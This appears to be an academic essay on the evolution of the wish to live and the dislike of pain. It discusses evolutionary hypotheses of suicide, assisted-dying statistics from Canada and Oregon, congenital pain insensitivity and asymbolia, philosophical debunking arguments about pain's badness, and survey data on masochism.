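Neither figure measures how many people wish to die. The WHO estimates that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. Others think about it without acting, and some of those who die are ambivalent until the end. A death rate also records only how each person's life ended, so a woman who spent forty years wanting to live, then died in a crisis that might have passed within days, is counted only as a suicide.

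The number of suicides is uncertain. WHO has good death records for 86 of the 183 countries it covers and relies on modelling for the rest, where about 61% of suicides occur. Officials also often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. WHO is confident, however, that there are effective ways to prevent suicide, which would be surprising if most people who die this way had no preference to live.

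### Dying for relatives

William Hamilton showed in the 1960s how selection could favour dying for others. Hamilton's rule is that a tendency to help can spread when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipients gain, and r is how closely the helper and recipients are related. For full siblings r is 0.5, because a rare gene in one has an even chance of being in the other. It is also 0.5 between parent and child, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0.125 between first cousins.

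Suppose a man can save three full siblings only by dying, and all four have equal prospects of having children. A gene that led him to do it would lose one carrier and save an average of 1.5 (0.5 for each sibling), so selection can favour the sacrifice. Saving two siblings would only balance the loss, and he would have to save nine cousins for selection to favour it.

Relatives rarely have equal reproductive prospects. A mother who can expect one more child meets the condition by dying to save a single daughter who can expect two and a half (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25), provided the mother leaves no other children who depend on her. Most people who help in an emergency also risk death rather than accept certain death. If someone runs into a burning house with a one-in-ten chance of dying, the expected loss is 0.1. This is less than the benefit of saving a sibling (0.5) or even a cousin (0.125), but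 more than the benefit of saving a second cousin (about 0.03). Selection should therefore have favoured readiness to take risks for close family much more often than readiness to die for certain. People don't need to calculate any of this, since a parent's love for a child can produce roughly the same behaviour.

An organism can also lose almost no reproduction by dying. Ants, bees and wasps have sterile workers that die defending the colony, and the bacterium *E. coli* can destroy itself when a virus infects it, which protects related bacteria nearby. *Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior* (Syme, Garfield and Hagen, 2015) cites evidence that this happens even when the bacteria are not very closely related. This makes sense because an infected bacterium probably had few descendants to lose.

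Hamilton's rule is consistent with a parent wanting to live and still dying for a child. Nearly any parent who does so would have preferred a rescue in which both survived, but love for the child outweighed the wish to live.

### Dying for strangers

People also die for comrades, fellow believers and strangers. Between unrelated people r is close to zero, so rb is too, and Hamilton's rule does not explain why they would sacrifice anything for each other.

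One proposed explanation for self-sacrifice is reciprocity. In Robert Trivers's 1971 example, a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of dying with him. If two people each save the other once, each cuts their risk of death from one in two to roughly one in ten. This can explain risky help between neighbours who are likely to need each other. It cannot explain accepting certain death, unless the community helps the dead person's children in return, and it does not explain well why someone would take risks for a stranger who will soon leave.

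Another proposal is that people learn self-sacrifice from their culture. Societies honour those who die for them, support the families of the dead and shame deserters. A young man who grows up with such norms may come to feel that deserting would be worse than dying. The norms can last despite the deaths they cause because people copy those whom others admire, and because groups whose members defend one another may outlast other groups. Some deaths in the accounts that Syme and colleagues collected seem to fit this explanation, such as those of Chinese loyalists who died in protest after the fall of the Ming dynasty, and of people who died out of loyalty to a master.

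The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues use the term identity fusion for a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person responds to a threat to the group as a personal threat. When Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others surveyed Libyan revolutionaries after the fighting of 2011, most said they felt as closely bound to their battalion as to their family. Front-line fighters were more likely than men in supporting roles to name the battalion as their closest bond. The survey came after the fighting, so the danger may have created the bond as much as the bond made men willing to face danger. If growing up together and sharing hardship were signs of kinship among human ancestors, army life may arouse feelings that evolved to protect relatives. Some military sacrifice would then be a by-product of kin selection.

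These proposals can all be true of the same soldier. In each, he dies for something he values more than his life, though he would usually have been glad to keep both.

### Could suicide itself be an adaptation?

The psychologist Denys deCatanzaro extended Hamilton's reasoning to suicide. He hypothesised that selection favoured suicide in people who were unlikely to have more children and whose survival placed a heavy burden on their relatives. If a sick man could expect 0.1 more children, and his sister would have 0.3 fewer because she cared for him, his death would satisfy Hamilton's rule, since 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than 0.1. The hypothesis is supported by the findings that suicide rates rise with age and that terminally ill people often say they feel they are a burden. It does not imply that anyone ought to die. It also concerns actual effects on relatives, and people who feel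 that they are a burden may be wrong.

The bargaining hypothesis is based on the fact that most suicide attempts are not fatal. On this account, risking one's life is a signal of desperate need, and the deaths that result are accidental. Biologists give a similar explanation for the loud begging of baby birds, which may attract predators. Suppose begging carries a 5% chance of being eaten. If more food would raise a well-fed chick's chance of survival from 80% to 82%, begging lowers its overall chance to about 78% (0.95 × 82%). If more food would raise a starving chick's chance from 20% to 60%, begging raises its overall chance to 57% (0.95 × 60%). Parents can therefore treat begging as a reliable sign of need.

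Likewise, people facing abuse or a forced marriage may be unable to escape by themselves, and those around them may doubt how serious the trouble is. According to the hypothesis, despair evolved because it sometimes brought help, so these people may feel only despair and need not be bluffing or calculating.

Syme and colleagues tested both hypotheses against anthropologists' accounts of 60 cultures from around the world. They found material on suicide for 53 of them and divided it into 474 records. Of these, 224 described particular cases and 250 described how a culture explained or judged suicide. Two of the researchers noted whether each record contained the features that each hypothesis predicts.

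| Feature | Hypothesis that predicts it | Share of cultures with at least one such record |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to the person's prospects | Bargaining | 88.7% |
| Powerlessness | Bargaining | 84.9% |
| Conflict with others | Bargaining | 77.4% |
| The person was a burden on others | deCatanzaro's | 30.2% |
| Others were worse off afterwards | Bargaining | 39.6% |
| Others were better off afterwards | deCatanzaro's | 5.7% |

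At least one feature of the bargaining hypothesis appeared in 80.6% of the records, and at least one feature of deCatanzaro's hypothesis appeared in 22.8%. The comparison slightly favours bargaining because the researchers looked for about twice as many of its features. If every feature had appeared independently in 12% of records, the figures would have been about 80% and 54%. The actual 22.8% is far below 54%, so the number of features does not explain the whole gap.

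The records that best fit deCatanzaro's hypothesis concerned old or infirm people, especially in societies far from the equator. In one account of the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, old people who could no longer keep up with the group sometimes asked a relative to end their lives. But 25.9% of the records described people with good prospects of having or helping children, while 15.2% described people with poor prospects. Syme and colleagues also ask why a burdensome person would not leave instead, since leaving would relieve the family and preserve some chance of survival. They suggest that such deaths may be a by-product of the drive to avoid pain.

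The bargaining hypothesis did better, particularly for teenagers and young adults, but much of the evidence for it would fit other explanations equally well. Conflict, loss and powerlessness make people miserable, so one would expect them before a suicide even if suicide had never helped anyone. Outcomes are a better test, but the evidence on them is thinner. Of 84 records in which the person survived, 30 mentioned that their situation later improved in some way. Anthropologists may be more likely to hear about and record these cases than ones in which nothing changed. In 7.6% of the records, the person was in conflict with an enemy or an institution that had no stake in whether they lived.

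About 85% of the suicidal acts in the records ended in death, but the hypothesis predicts that most people survive. Syme and colleagues think that people remember deaths better than attempts, and that a lack of medical care may have made attempts more dangerous. They also admit that the coders knew the hypotheses, and that most of the documents date from the twentieth century, when many of these societies had already changed greatly. Whatever selection may once have favoured, people who attempt suicide today are in great danger. In modern studies that Syme and colleagues cite, people who had harmed themselves were about 30 to 95 times as likely as the general population to die by suicide, depending on the study and on their sex.

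Later work has not settled the question. *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (Gaffney, Adams and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of signalling to depression. In *When Saying "Sorry" Isn't Enough*, Syme and Hagen found mixed support for the idea that some suicidal behaviour after a serious wrong is a costly apology. In *Three evolutionary theories of suicide and their irrelevance for individual suicides*, Lester looked for signs of bargaining, burden and apology in notes by people who had attempted or died by suicide, and rarely found any. He concludes that the theories are inadequate for modern individuals. The lack of such signs counts against the theories as descriptions of what people think, but their supporters never claimed that people are aware of the function of their feelings.

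If the bargaining hypothesis is right, suicide attempts depend on a preference to live, since risking a life one does not value would not show how great one's need is. The records mostly describe people who wanted a different marriage, an end to abuse or relief from disgrace, and few seem to describe someone who would have turned down a better life.

### Pain, intelligence and illness

C. A. Soper thinks suicide has never been useful and is a by-product of two adaptations that are. Pain, including grief and shame, evolved to make animals do whatever will stop it. Human intelligence evolved for other reasons, but it allows people to understand that death would end their pain. This would explain why suicide occurs in so many cultures and why it is rare in young children, who feel pain but understand death less well. Children under 15 account for only about 3% of the records that Syme and colleagues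 collected, though the bargaining hypothesis also predicts few of them.

Most people who suffer badly do not end their lives, and Soper has to explain this too. He proposes that humans evolved defences against suicide, such as hope, love and the conviction that suicide is wrong. More controversially, he suggests that some mental disorders are emergency defences, which dull the pain or make it harder to act on. This claim is hard to disprove, because any suicide by a depressed person can be explained as a defence that failed. The basic account of pain and intelligence does not depend on this claim and seems more plausible, partly because it does not assume that suicide has any benefit.

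Most mental health researchers attribute suicidal behaviour to illness. Syme and colleagues disagree, but they cite an estimate that major depression accounts for nearly half of the worldwide disease burden from suicidality, and they report a high lifetime risk among people with schizophrenia. Mental illness appears in only about 10% of their own records, though they are certain that this figure is too low. Illness alone is an incomplete explanation, since most people with depression do not die by suicide. Syme and colleagues quote a review's conclusion that the known risk factors "mostly do not account for why people try to end their lives".

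Soper's by-product account is compatible with explanations based on illness, because depression can cause the pain. Syme and colleagues argue that if the bargaining hypothesis is correct, someone who is being abused needs protection from the abuser, not treatment for a supposed dysfunction. But a person may well need both, whichever hypothesis is right.

Severe depression is the hardest case to classify because it can take away a person's interest in everything they used to live for. For a time, they may have no preference to live, rather than one that is outweighed by pain. The interest usually returns when the depression lifts. A preference to live is still typical of humans even though illness can suspend it for months, just as walking is still typical even though people break their legs.

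### The wish to die in serious illness

Dying people can often describe what they want, and many describe more than one wish. *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance*, a study of expert opinion in palliative care, notes that a desire to die can coexist with a will to live, and that both may change. *Wishes to die at the end of life* reports the same from interviews with people who had cancer, organ failure, neurological disease or frailty. Some wanted to die only in an imagined future where their condition had become unbearable. In *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, the wish could disappear when a patient's situation improved and return when the original problem came back.

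The psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues measured such changes in Canada in the 1990s. Of 200 terminally ill patients, 44.5% had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 8.5% had a serious and persistent desire for it. The researchers interviewed six of these again after two weeks, and the desire had weakened in four, though six patients are too few to give a rate. In a later study, 168 cancer patients repeatedly rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. The typical change was under 10 points, but the largest change within thirty days averaged 68. So a patient's will to live may be steady for days and then change sharply, and a single conversation may take place when it is unusually high or low.

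Where assisted dying is legal, official reports list the reasons doctors or nurses record. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers the 16,499 people who received it in 2024, and separates those whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable (95.6%) from the rest. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) covers 400 deaths. Each person could have several reasons.

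| Reason recorded | Canada, death foreseeable | Canada, death not foreseeable | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of meaningful or enjoyable activities | 95.1% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Loss of independence or autonomy | 75.4% | 78.7% | 89.0% |
| Loss of dignity | 63.5% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Poor control of pain, or worry about it | 55.9% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Feeling like a burden on others | 48.4% | 50.3% | 39.8% |
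| Isolation or loneliness | 21.9% | 44.7% | not listed |

The Canadian and Oregon reports on assisted dying define patients' reasons differently, and doctors choosing from a printed list may miss what mattered most to the patient. Even so, the most common reason in Canada is the loss of activities that made life worth living, and in Oregon it ties with the loss of autonomy. In Bernard Williams's terms, these people may no longer be able to satisfy the desires that gave them a reason to go on. Feeling like a burden is common, as deCatanzaro would expect, but Health Canada found that it was the only source of suffering in fewer than five cases.

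Assisted deaths made up 5.1% of deaths in Canada in 2024 and about 1.0% in Oregon in 2025. The wish to die is very unlikely to be five times as common in Canada. Oregon restricts assistance to people whom doctors expect to die within six months, and Canada does not, which is probably one of several reasons for the difference.

Many people who ask for assistance in dying never use it. In Canada, 692 people withdrew their requests in 2024, 68 of them immediately before the procedure. Of the 689 whose reasons were on record, 315 had accepted another way to relieve their suffering. Another 4,017 people died of other causes first, and 1,661 of these had never chosen a date. Health Canada suggests that for some people approval itself relieves distress, because it gives them a sense of control. In Oregon, 5,520 people have received prescriptions for lethal drugs since the law passed in 1997, and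 67% are known to have died from taking them.

Those who withdrew after finding relief evidently still wanted to live, but their suffering had outweighed that preference. The same is probably true of many who went ahead, since their recorded reasons concern what illness had taken from them, though it may not be true of everyone. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* summarises a study that followed people with advanced cancer in Toronto. Some thought of an earlier death as a possible way out, and some wished for it in despair when their condition worsened. In the last weeks of life, some wished for it as a way of letting go.

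*Understanding death wishes in later life*, a review of research on older people, describes considered wishes to die that often occur without clinical depression. People with such wishes may come closest to having no preference to live. It is hard to estimate how rare they are, because studies define a settled wish to die differently. *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer* counted only wishes that patients had repeated and reasoned through, excluding passing crises and major depression, and found few. Even someone with a settled wish to die may have spent the previous eighty years wanting to live.

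## The dislike of pain

Pain can outweigh the wish to live, but animals probably feel pain because it helps them survive. A dog with a thorn in its paw lifts the paw, keeps its weight off it until the wound heals and avoids the thorn bush next time. A reflex can lift the paw before the dog feels anything, so pain is probably more useful afterwards, when the dog has to rest the paw and learn from the injury.

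A person with a burnt hand can say where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it stings or throbs. The person also finds it unpleasant. The assumption that strangers dislike pain concerns only this unpleasantness, which accompanies the sensation so often that the two seem to be one thing. Studies of people who feel no pain, and of people who seem to feel it without minding, help to tell them apart.

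### People who cannot feel pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes three families in northern Pakistan in which related parents had children who could not feel pain but were otherwise healthy. The researchers traced the condition to SCN9A, a gene for a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. Nerve cells that detect injury make a lot of this channel. Each family had a different mutation, and all three mutations stopped the channel from working.

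Affected members of these families could feel touch and temperature, and several had broken bones without noticing, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Gene mutation blocks pain*. The research began with a ten-year-old street performer. HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain* reports that he put knives through his arms, walked on hot coals, and died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house. Because he felt no pain, he could not learn from smaller falls, as most boys do, that landing hurts.

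Three Bedouin sisters with SCN9A mutations, aged 15, 5 and 3, had suffered burns, broken bones, the loss of toes and repeated bone infections. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* reports that they had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. They could feel a light touch or a pinprick, but squeezing the Achilles tendon did not bother them. Their family found out about one girl's broken shoulder from the swelling and another's broken shin from her limp, signs that come later than pain and are easier to miss.

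Knowing about a danger does not fully replace pain. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old Chinese man who had often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes, though he presumably knew that cigarettes burn. In his thirties, many small injuries, which he could not feel, destroyed several of his joints. People who feel pain protect their joints without thinking, by shifting their weight or resting when something aches. The man's brother, who had similar symptoms, died in an accident.

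Doctors tend to write about patients who have come to harm, so these reports may exaggerate how badly people without pain usually fare. Some have children. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman who had three and felt no pain in childbirth. She also had appendicitis without pain, which would have been extremely dangerous for an ancestor without surgeons. Her SCN9A channel did not work at all, but she remembered one headache, and her sister, who had the same condition, reported bowel pain. So losing this channel completely may not remove every kind of pain.

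These harmful mutations can survive because a person with one working copy of the gene feels pain normally. Suppose one copy in a thousand is faulty. A child of unrelated parents then has a one in a million chance of inheriting two faulty copies. If the parents are first cousins, the chance is about one in 16,000, because both may have inherited the same faulty copy from a shared grandparent. Selection acts only on the few people with two faulty copies, so it can hardly remove the copies in people who have only one.

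These cases are good evidence that pain protects people. They do not show how much of the protection comes from its unpleasantness, because people without pain lack both the sensation and the unpleasantness.

### Pain that people do not mind

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but hardly reacted when someone pricked, pinched or struck her. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their observation that she never tried to avoid the investigator. The condition, pain asymbolia, usually follows damage to the brain. *Pain asymbolia* reports that Schilder described eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, and suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors assume. But *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* gives a total of only about thirty reported cases.

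Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six more stroke patients in 1988. They recognised painful stimuli as painful but did not pull away, and they showed either no emotion or an inappropriate one. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and were not worried by this. If these descriptions are right, much of the protection that pain gives people comes from its unpleasantness.

The neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed an explanation in the 1960s. One region of the brain registers bodily sensations, and others, including the amygdala, give them emotional force. He suggested that damage to the insula, a fold of the brain between these regions, could disconnect them, so that patients would still recognise the sensation but not be distressed by it.

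The philosopher Colin Klein instead calls asymbolia "depersonalization for pain". Gerrans (2020) develops this idea in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*. On his account, the brain expects an injury to cause distress, and when none comes, patients feel as though the pain is in their body but is not theirs. He compares this to a disorder in which people recognise a relative's face but feel none of the usual familiarity, so the relative seems like a stranger.

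Berthier's patients also did not react to threatening gestures, and five of the six did not react to verbal threats. This fits Klein's view better than Geschwind's. A raised fist causes no bodily sensation, so a severed connection between sensation and emotion would not explain why they ignored it. They may have lost a more general concern for what happens to their bodies. Language problems could also be part of the explanation, at least for some patients. Schilder and Stengel's patient had trouble understanding speech, which makes it hard to know what she felt.

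Others doubt that insula damage causes the condition. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with the amygdala and another region involved in emotion, but still found pain unpleasant. It also points out that Berthier's patients often had damage to neighbouring regions too, that he tested them soon after their strokes, and that nobody has replicated his result. Insula damage makes some people less sensitive to pain and others more so. These findings are a strong objection to Geschwind's explanation and to the part of Gerrans's that relies on the insula, but they do not show that the patients minded their pain.

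Patients' reports are more familiar evidence that the sensation and its unpleasantness can separate. Street notes that some patients in terrible pain have said, after certain drugs or operations, that they felt the same sensation but it no longer bothered them. She would not call this pain, because on the definition she prefers, a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it as a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it. When a patient stops minding the sensation, it stops being a pain, much as Romeo would stop being Juliet's beloved if she no longer loved him, even if he had not changed.

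If pain is by definition a sensation that the person dislikes, the claim that everyone dislikes pain is true but uninformative. The claim to test is that nearly everyone dislikes the sensations that cuts, burns and broken bones cause. Known exceptions include patients with asymbolia and some people who seek out these sensations.

### Street on broken bones

Street gives an evolutionary explanation for why animals hate the sensations of injury. She asks the reader to imagine a creature that "relished and sought after the sensations of its bones breaking and its tissues tearing". Such a creature would leave far fewer descendants than creatures that hated these sensations, so today's animals descend from the ones that hated them.

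She uses this against philosophers who say that pain is bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If they reject her definition, they must allow that someone could enjoy a pain. She imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medicine makes him like the sensation. He still has a reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it seems odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If these philosophers accept her definition, they concede that whether a sensation is bad depends on the sufferer's attitude to it.

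In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune replies that Street fails to distinguish four responses to a sensation: disliking it, feeling moved to stop it, taking it as a reason to act, and judging it to be bad. A crab may be capable of the first two without being able to judge anything. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit accept that pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it. They deny only that its badness depends on the sufferer's judgement. On their view, someone in agony who sincerely said "this isn't bad" would be mistaken. Skarsaune's reply seems fair, though it makes their view much closer to Street's than it appeared in the original dispute.

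### Is the belief that pain is bad easy to debunk?

An evolutionary debunking argument holds that a belief loses support if selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) applied such arguments to some moral beliefs but not others. They thought selection explained the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is wrong, and people's special concern for themselves and their relatives. They argued that it could not explain the principle that each individual's good matters equally, because acting on that principle would often mean helping strangers at the expense of one's own family. They concluded that people reach this principle by reason, which evolved because it solved other problems. This supports utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about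 as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants all this for the sake of argument but objects that the principle gives no guidance without an account of what is good or bad for people. Singer's utilitarianism needs the belief that pain is bad, and Kahane, citing Street's creature with the broken bones, thinks hardly any belief is easier to explain by selection. If that explanation undermines the belief, the only views of well-being left are ones that selection would never have favoured, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation. A utilitarian who trusted only such views would have no reason to want an anaesthetic for a stranger having a tooth out.

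Kahane also argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot exempt only the belief that pain is bad from the evolutionary argument by saying that it still seems true on careful reflection. Parents can say the same of the belief that they have special duties to their own children, so the argument undermines either both beliefs or neither.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if every theory of well-being were open to debunking, none would be worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to the situation of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest, because they no longer have a reason to think he is great at all. He may still be great, and pain may still be bad, because debunking removes the support for a belief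 without showing it to be false.

In a 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued instead that selection did not produce the belief that pain is bad, because people already avoid pain for how it feels and the belief would have given them no further advantage. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, objects that this argument proves too much, because it would also imply that selection did not produce the belief that incest is wrong, since disgust already keeps most people away from incest. He adds that selection could have produced the dislike of pain, which could in turn have produced the belief. The belief would then be a by-product, but it would still come from a process unrelated to its truth.

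The belief may also be useful. In an unpublished draft, Davies (2015) suggests that it helps a creature to feel that some things really matter, because its desires sometimes fail to protect it. A man with toothache may feel no dread of next month's pain and be tempted to cancel the dentist. He is more likely to go if he thinks that future pain is bad whether or not he dreads it now. Davies calls this only a story, but it is enough to cast doubt on the 2014 answer.

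In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their case for equal concern and against egoism "persuasive but not decisive". Kahane's objection applies to this weaker claim too. If evolutionary history gives people some reason to doubt their special concern for themselves, it gives them about as much reason to doubt that pain is bad.

Jaquet suggests that utilitarians can hold that everyone's good matters equally, whatever anyone's attitude, and also that pain is bad for a person because that person dislikes it. Selection then doesn't undermine the belief that pain is bad, since it produced the dislike that makes the belief true. On this view, if selection had made people want pain, pain would have been good for them. Many people would find that hard to accept, although it seems less strange if, as Street proposes, the word "pain" applies only to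 sensations that people dislike.

### Bramble's reversal

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by questioning the evolutionary explanation. He points out that the example of Street's creature, which is fond of its injuries, shows only that such fondness is dangerous, not that creatures benefit from believing pain is bad. Someone who already hates pain has plenty of motive to avoid it, and the belief might even do harm if it led a mother to relieve her own pain instead of caring for her children. He allows, as Jaquet later does, that the belief could be a by-product of the hatred, so he asks whether selection explains the hatred.

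Hating pain helps an animal avoid injury only if injury hurts. Bramble thinks Street and Kahane take this link for granted, and he suggests that the link is what evolved. Perhaps the earliest creatures hated pain, but injury did not cause them any. Then a chance mutation made some of them feel pain when they were injured. Because they hated the feeling, they avoided injury and left more descendants, until injury hurt nearly all of them. On this account, selection did not make animals hate pain, because they already hated it before injury caused it.

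The original hatred of pain still needs explaining, and Bramble suggests that pain really is bad and that even simple creatures respond to its badness. If so, the belief that pain is bad has better support than most beliefs about value. He concedes in a footnote that something other than usefulness or badness might explain the hatred, but he does not pursue this possibility.

Street's definition provides such an explanation. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it dislikes it, then every creature that has ever felt pain has disliked it. This needs no further explanation, just as we don't need to explain why all widows have been married. Bramble needs pain to be a feeling that creatures could in principle have failed to dislike, and then has to explain why they all dislike it.

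Bramble considers a third possibility, that hatred of pain and pain's link to injury evolved together. Animals face burns, bites, falls and many other dangers. Selection could give them a separate desire to avoid each one or, more efficiently, a single feeling that they hate and that all these dangers trigger. Bramble accepts that if this happened, the debunking argument would succeed.

He doubts that it did. If pain's only function were to be a feeling that animals hate, almost any feeling could have done the job, but pain seems worth hating and does not seem like an arbitrary choice. He expects the reply that people would naturally find a feeling aversive if selection had made them averse to it. He answers that people want many things not to happen, such as rain on a holiday, without finding them aversive in the way that pain is. If pain only had to be unwanted, it could have been more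 like those.

A feeling like mild disappointment would not protect anyone very well. Pain has to make a hunter stop running on a broken ankle, even with a deer in sight. Selection would therefore favour a feeling that takes over attention, and such a feeling would probably seem worth hating.

Three years earlier, Kahane had answered a similar appeal to what people can observe for themselves. Someone in pain may know exactly what it feels like, but it does not follow that they can observe that it is bad. Natural selection would have disposed them to think it bad in any case, so they cannot easily tell whether they have observed that it is bad or only inherited a tendency to believe it is.

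Pain also does not seem to be the only feeling worth hating. Nausea and the sense of suffocation are awful too, and neither feels much like a burn. If such different feelings can all seem to deserve hatred, the particular quality of a burn may matter less than Bramble supposes. He could reply that these feelings share an unpleasantness that merits hatred, but then it is hard to say how this unpleasantness differs from the sufferer's dislike of the feeling.

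### Which came first?

The explanations differ about what early animals were like and what selection did to them.

| | Hatred of the sensation evolved (Street, Kahane) | Painful injury evolved (Bramble) | Both evolved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early animals | Injury caused a sensation that some did not mind | Injury did not hurt, but all would hate any pain they felt | Neither the link nor the hatred was in place |
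| Animals that selection removed | Those that liked or ignored the sensation | Those that injury did not hurt | Those in which either was weaker |
| If injury became useful | Animals could come to like the sensation | Injury could stop hurting, but animals would still hate pain | Either could happen |

People with SCN9A mutations seem to resemble Bramble's early creatures, because they can live and think normally although injury does not hurt them. Patients with asymbolia seem to resemble the animals that Street's explanation requires, because they feel pain but do not mind it. But both conditions are faults in a system that had already evolved, so they can show that the sensation of pain is separate from the dislike of it, but not which evolved first.

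Asymbolia is still a problem for Bramble, because if pain is so plainly bad that no creature can help noticing it, the patients should notice it too. He could say that brain damage stops them from noticing, or agree with Street that what they feel is no longer pain. The first reply makes his claim harder to test. The second returns to defining pain partly by our dislike of it, which makes it unsurprising that creatures hate pain.

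His early creatures also need more explanation. If they sometimes felt pain unrelated to injury, its use is unclear, since it would only have distracted them. If they never felt pain, they were merely disposed to hate a feeling none of them had ever had, which could not have affected their behaviour. The hypothesis could still be true, but early animals would have left no sign of it.

Evidence about early animals is unlikely to settle how the dislike of pain evolved. A fossil may show that an animal survived a broken limb, but not how the break felt. Living animals with simple nervous systems are not much better evidence, because they have been evolving for as long as humans have. An animal that pulls away from heat may hate the feeling or feel nothing. Experiments can make this clearer, for example by testing whether an injured animal will give up food to get a painkiller. If it does, it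 probably minds its injury, but the result doesn't show how its ancestors came to mind injuries.

The best test may be in species where injury helps an animal to reproduce, such as those Vinding lists in which the young eat their mother. If selection can change which sensations animals hate, such a mother might have the usual sensation and enjoy it, whereas if Bramble is right, selection could only stop the injury from hurting. Researchers could check whether her injury-detecting nerves stop firing, or keep firing while parts of her brain that respond to food or warmth become active. Inactive nerves would be compatible with every explanation. Active nerves together with signs of enjoyment would be some evidence against Bramble, though he could reply that what she enjoyed was not pain.

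## Masochism

Brain damage stops people with asymbolia from minding pain, but some people with healthy brains seek out sensations that hurt. Some eat chillies until their eyes water, and some ask a sexual partner to whip them. If they like the pain itself, the dislike of pain is less widely shared than its evolutionary history would suggest. But they may like something else about the experience and dislike pain as much as anyone does.

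### Chillies, sad films and roller coasters

Well over two billion adults enjoy the burn of chilli, although people are born disliking it. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this benign masochism, the enjoyment of sensations that the body treats as threatening while knowing there is no real danger. Next Big Idea Club's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods* gives other examples, including painfully hot baths, marathons and films that make people cry or scream.

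In 2013, Rozin and his colleagues published a survey of these tastes among Americans. They asked 243 students and 147 older adults to rate how much they liked 30 things, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as I like anything"). The results below combine the two groups.

| | Average rating | Share rating it above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling physically active | 60 | 62% |
| Thrill rides | 57 | 64% |
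| Exhaustion after exercise | 55 | 58% |
| Spicy food | 55 | 64% |
| Sad music | 48 | 55% |
| Stinky cheese | 20 | 18% |
| Flashes of cold pain, as in a cold shower | 17 | 12% |

The flash of cold, one of the experiences closest to plain pain, had the lowest average rating. People who liked the burn of chilli were not much more likely than others to enjoy other kinds of pain.

Rozin thinks people enjoy realising that their body is reacting to a danger that does not exist. In an earlier experiment, he found that many chilli eaters' favourite cracker was only slightly milder than one they found unpleasant. To see whether other preferences worked this way, he and his colleagues asked 66 of the older adults whether their favourite version of something was the most extreme they could stand. Among people who liked roller coasters, 82% agreed that their favourite was the scariest they could stand.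 Only 29% of those who liked painful massage agreed that their favourite was the most painful they could stand, so people seem more willing to approach their limit with fear than with pain.

Other facts support the idea that the enjoyment depends on knowing one is safe. Nobody seems to enjoy nausea, perhaps because a sick person cannot be sure that nothing is wrong. Dogs and pigs in Mexican villages regularly eat chilli in leftovers without coming to prefer it, unlike the people who feed them. But Rozin has also reported that a few American pets acquired the taste, and they seem unlikely to have reasoned about whether the burn was dangerous.

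The survey left out sadomasochistic activities. In sexual masochism, a person becomes sexually aroused by receiving pain, being humiliated or submitting to someone else's control. Researchers usually study it as part of BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, and sadism and masochism). Liking chilli is not evidence of sexual masochism, and the two may have different causes.

### How many people are masochists?

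Survey estimates of how common masochism is range from about 1% to nearly half of adults. *Bondage-Discipline, Dominance-Submission and Sadomasochism (BDSM) From an Integrative Biopsychosocial Perspective* (De Neef, Coppens et al., 2019) compares the surveys from before 2019, and *Paraphilic Interests in the Swiss Population* (Baier, 2024) adds one from the canton of Zurich.

| Place | Respondents | What the researchers asked about | Share saying yes |
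|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 19,307, by telephone | Taking part in BDSM in the past year | About 2% of men, just over 1% of women |
| Sweden | 2,450, by questionnaire | Sadomasochistic behaviour | 2.2% |
| United States | 2,021, online | Finding pain as part of sex very or somewhat appealing | 11.4% |
| Canton of Zurich | 1,236, online | Masochistic arousal in the past year, at least rarely | About 18% |
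| Quebec | 1,040, online or by telephone | Ever having felt aroused while suffering, dominated or humiliated | 19.2% |
| Belgium | 1,027, online | Ever having done at least one of 54 activities | 46.8% |

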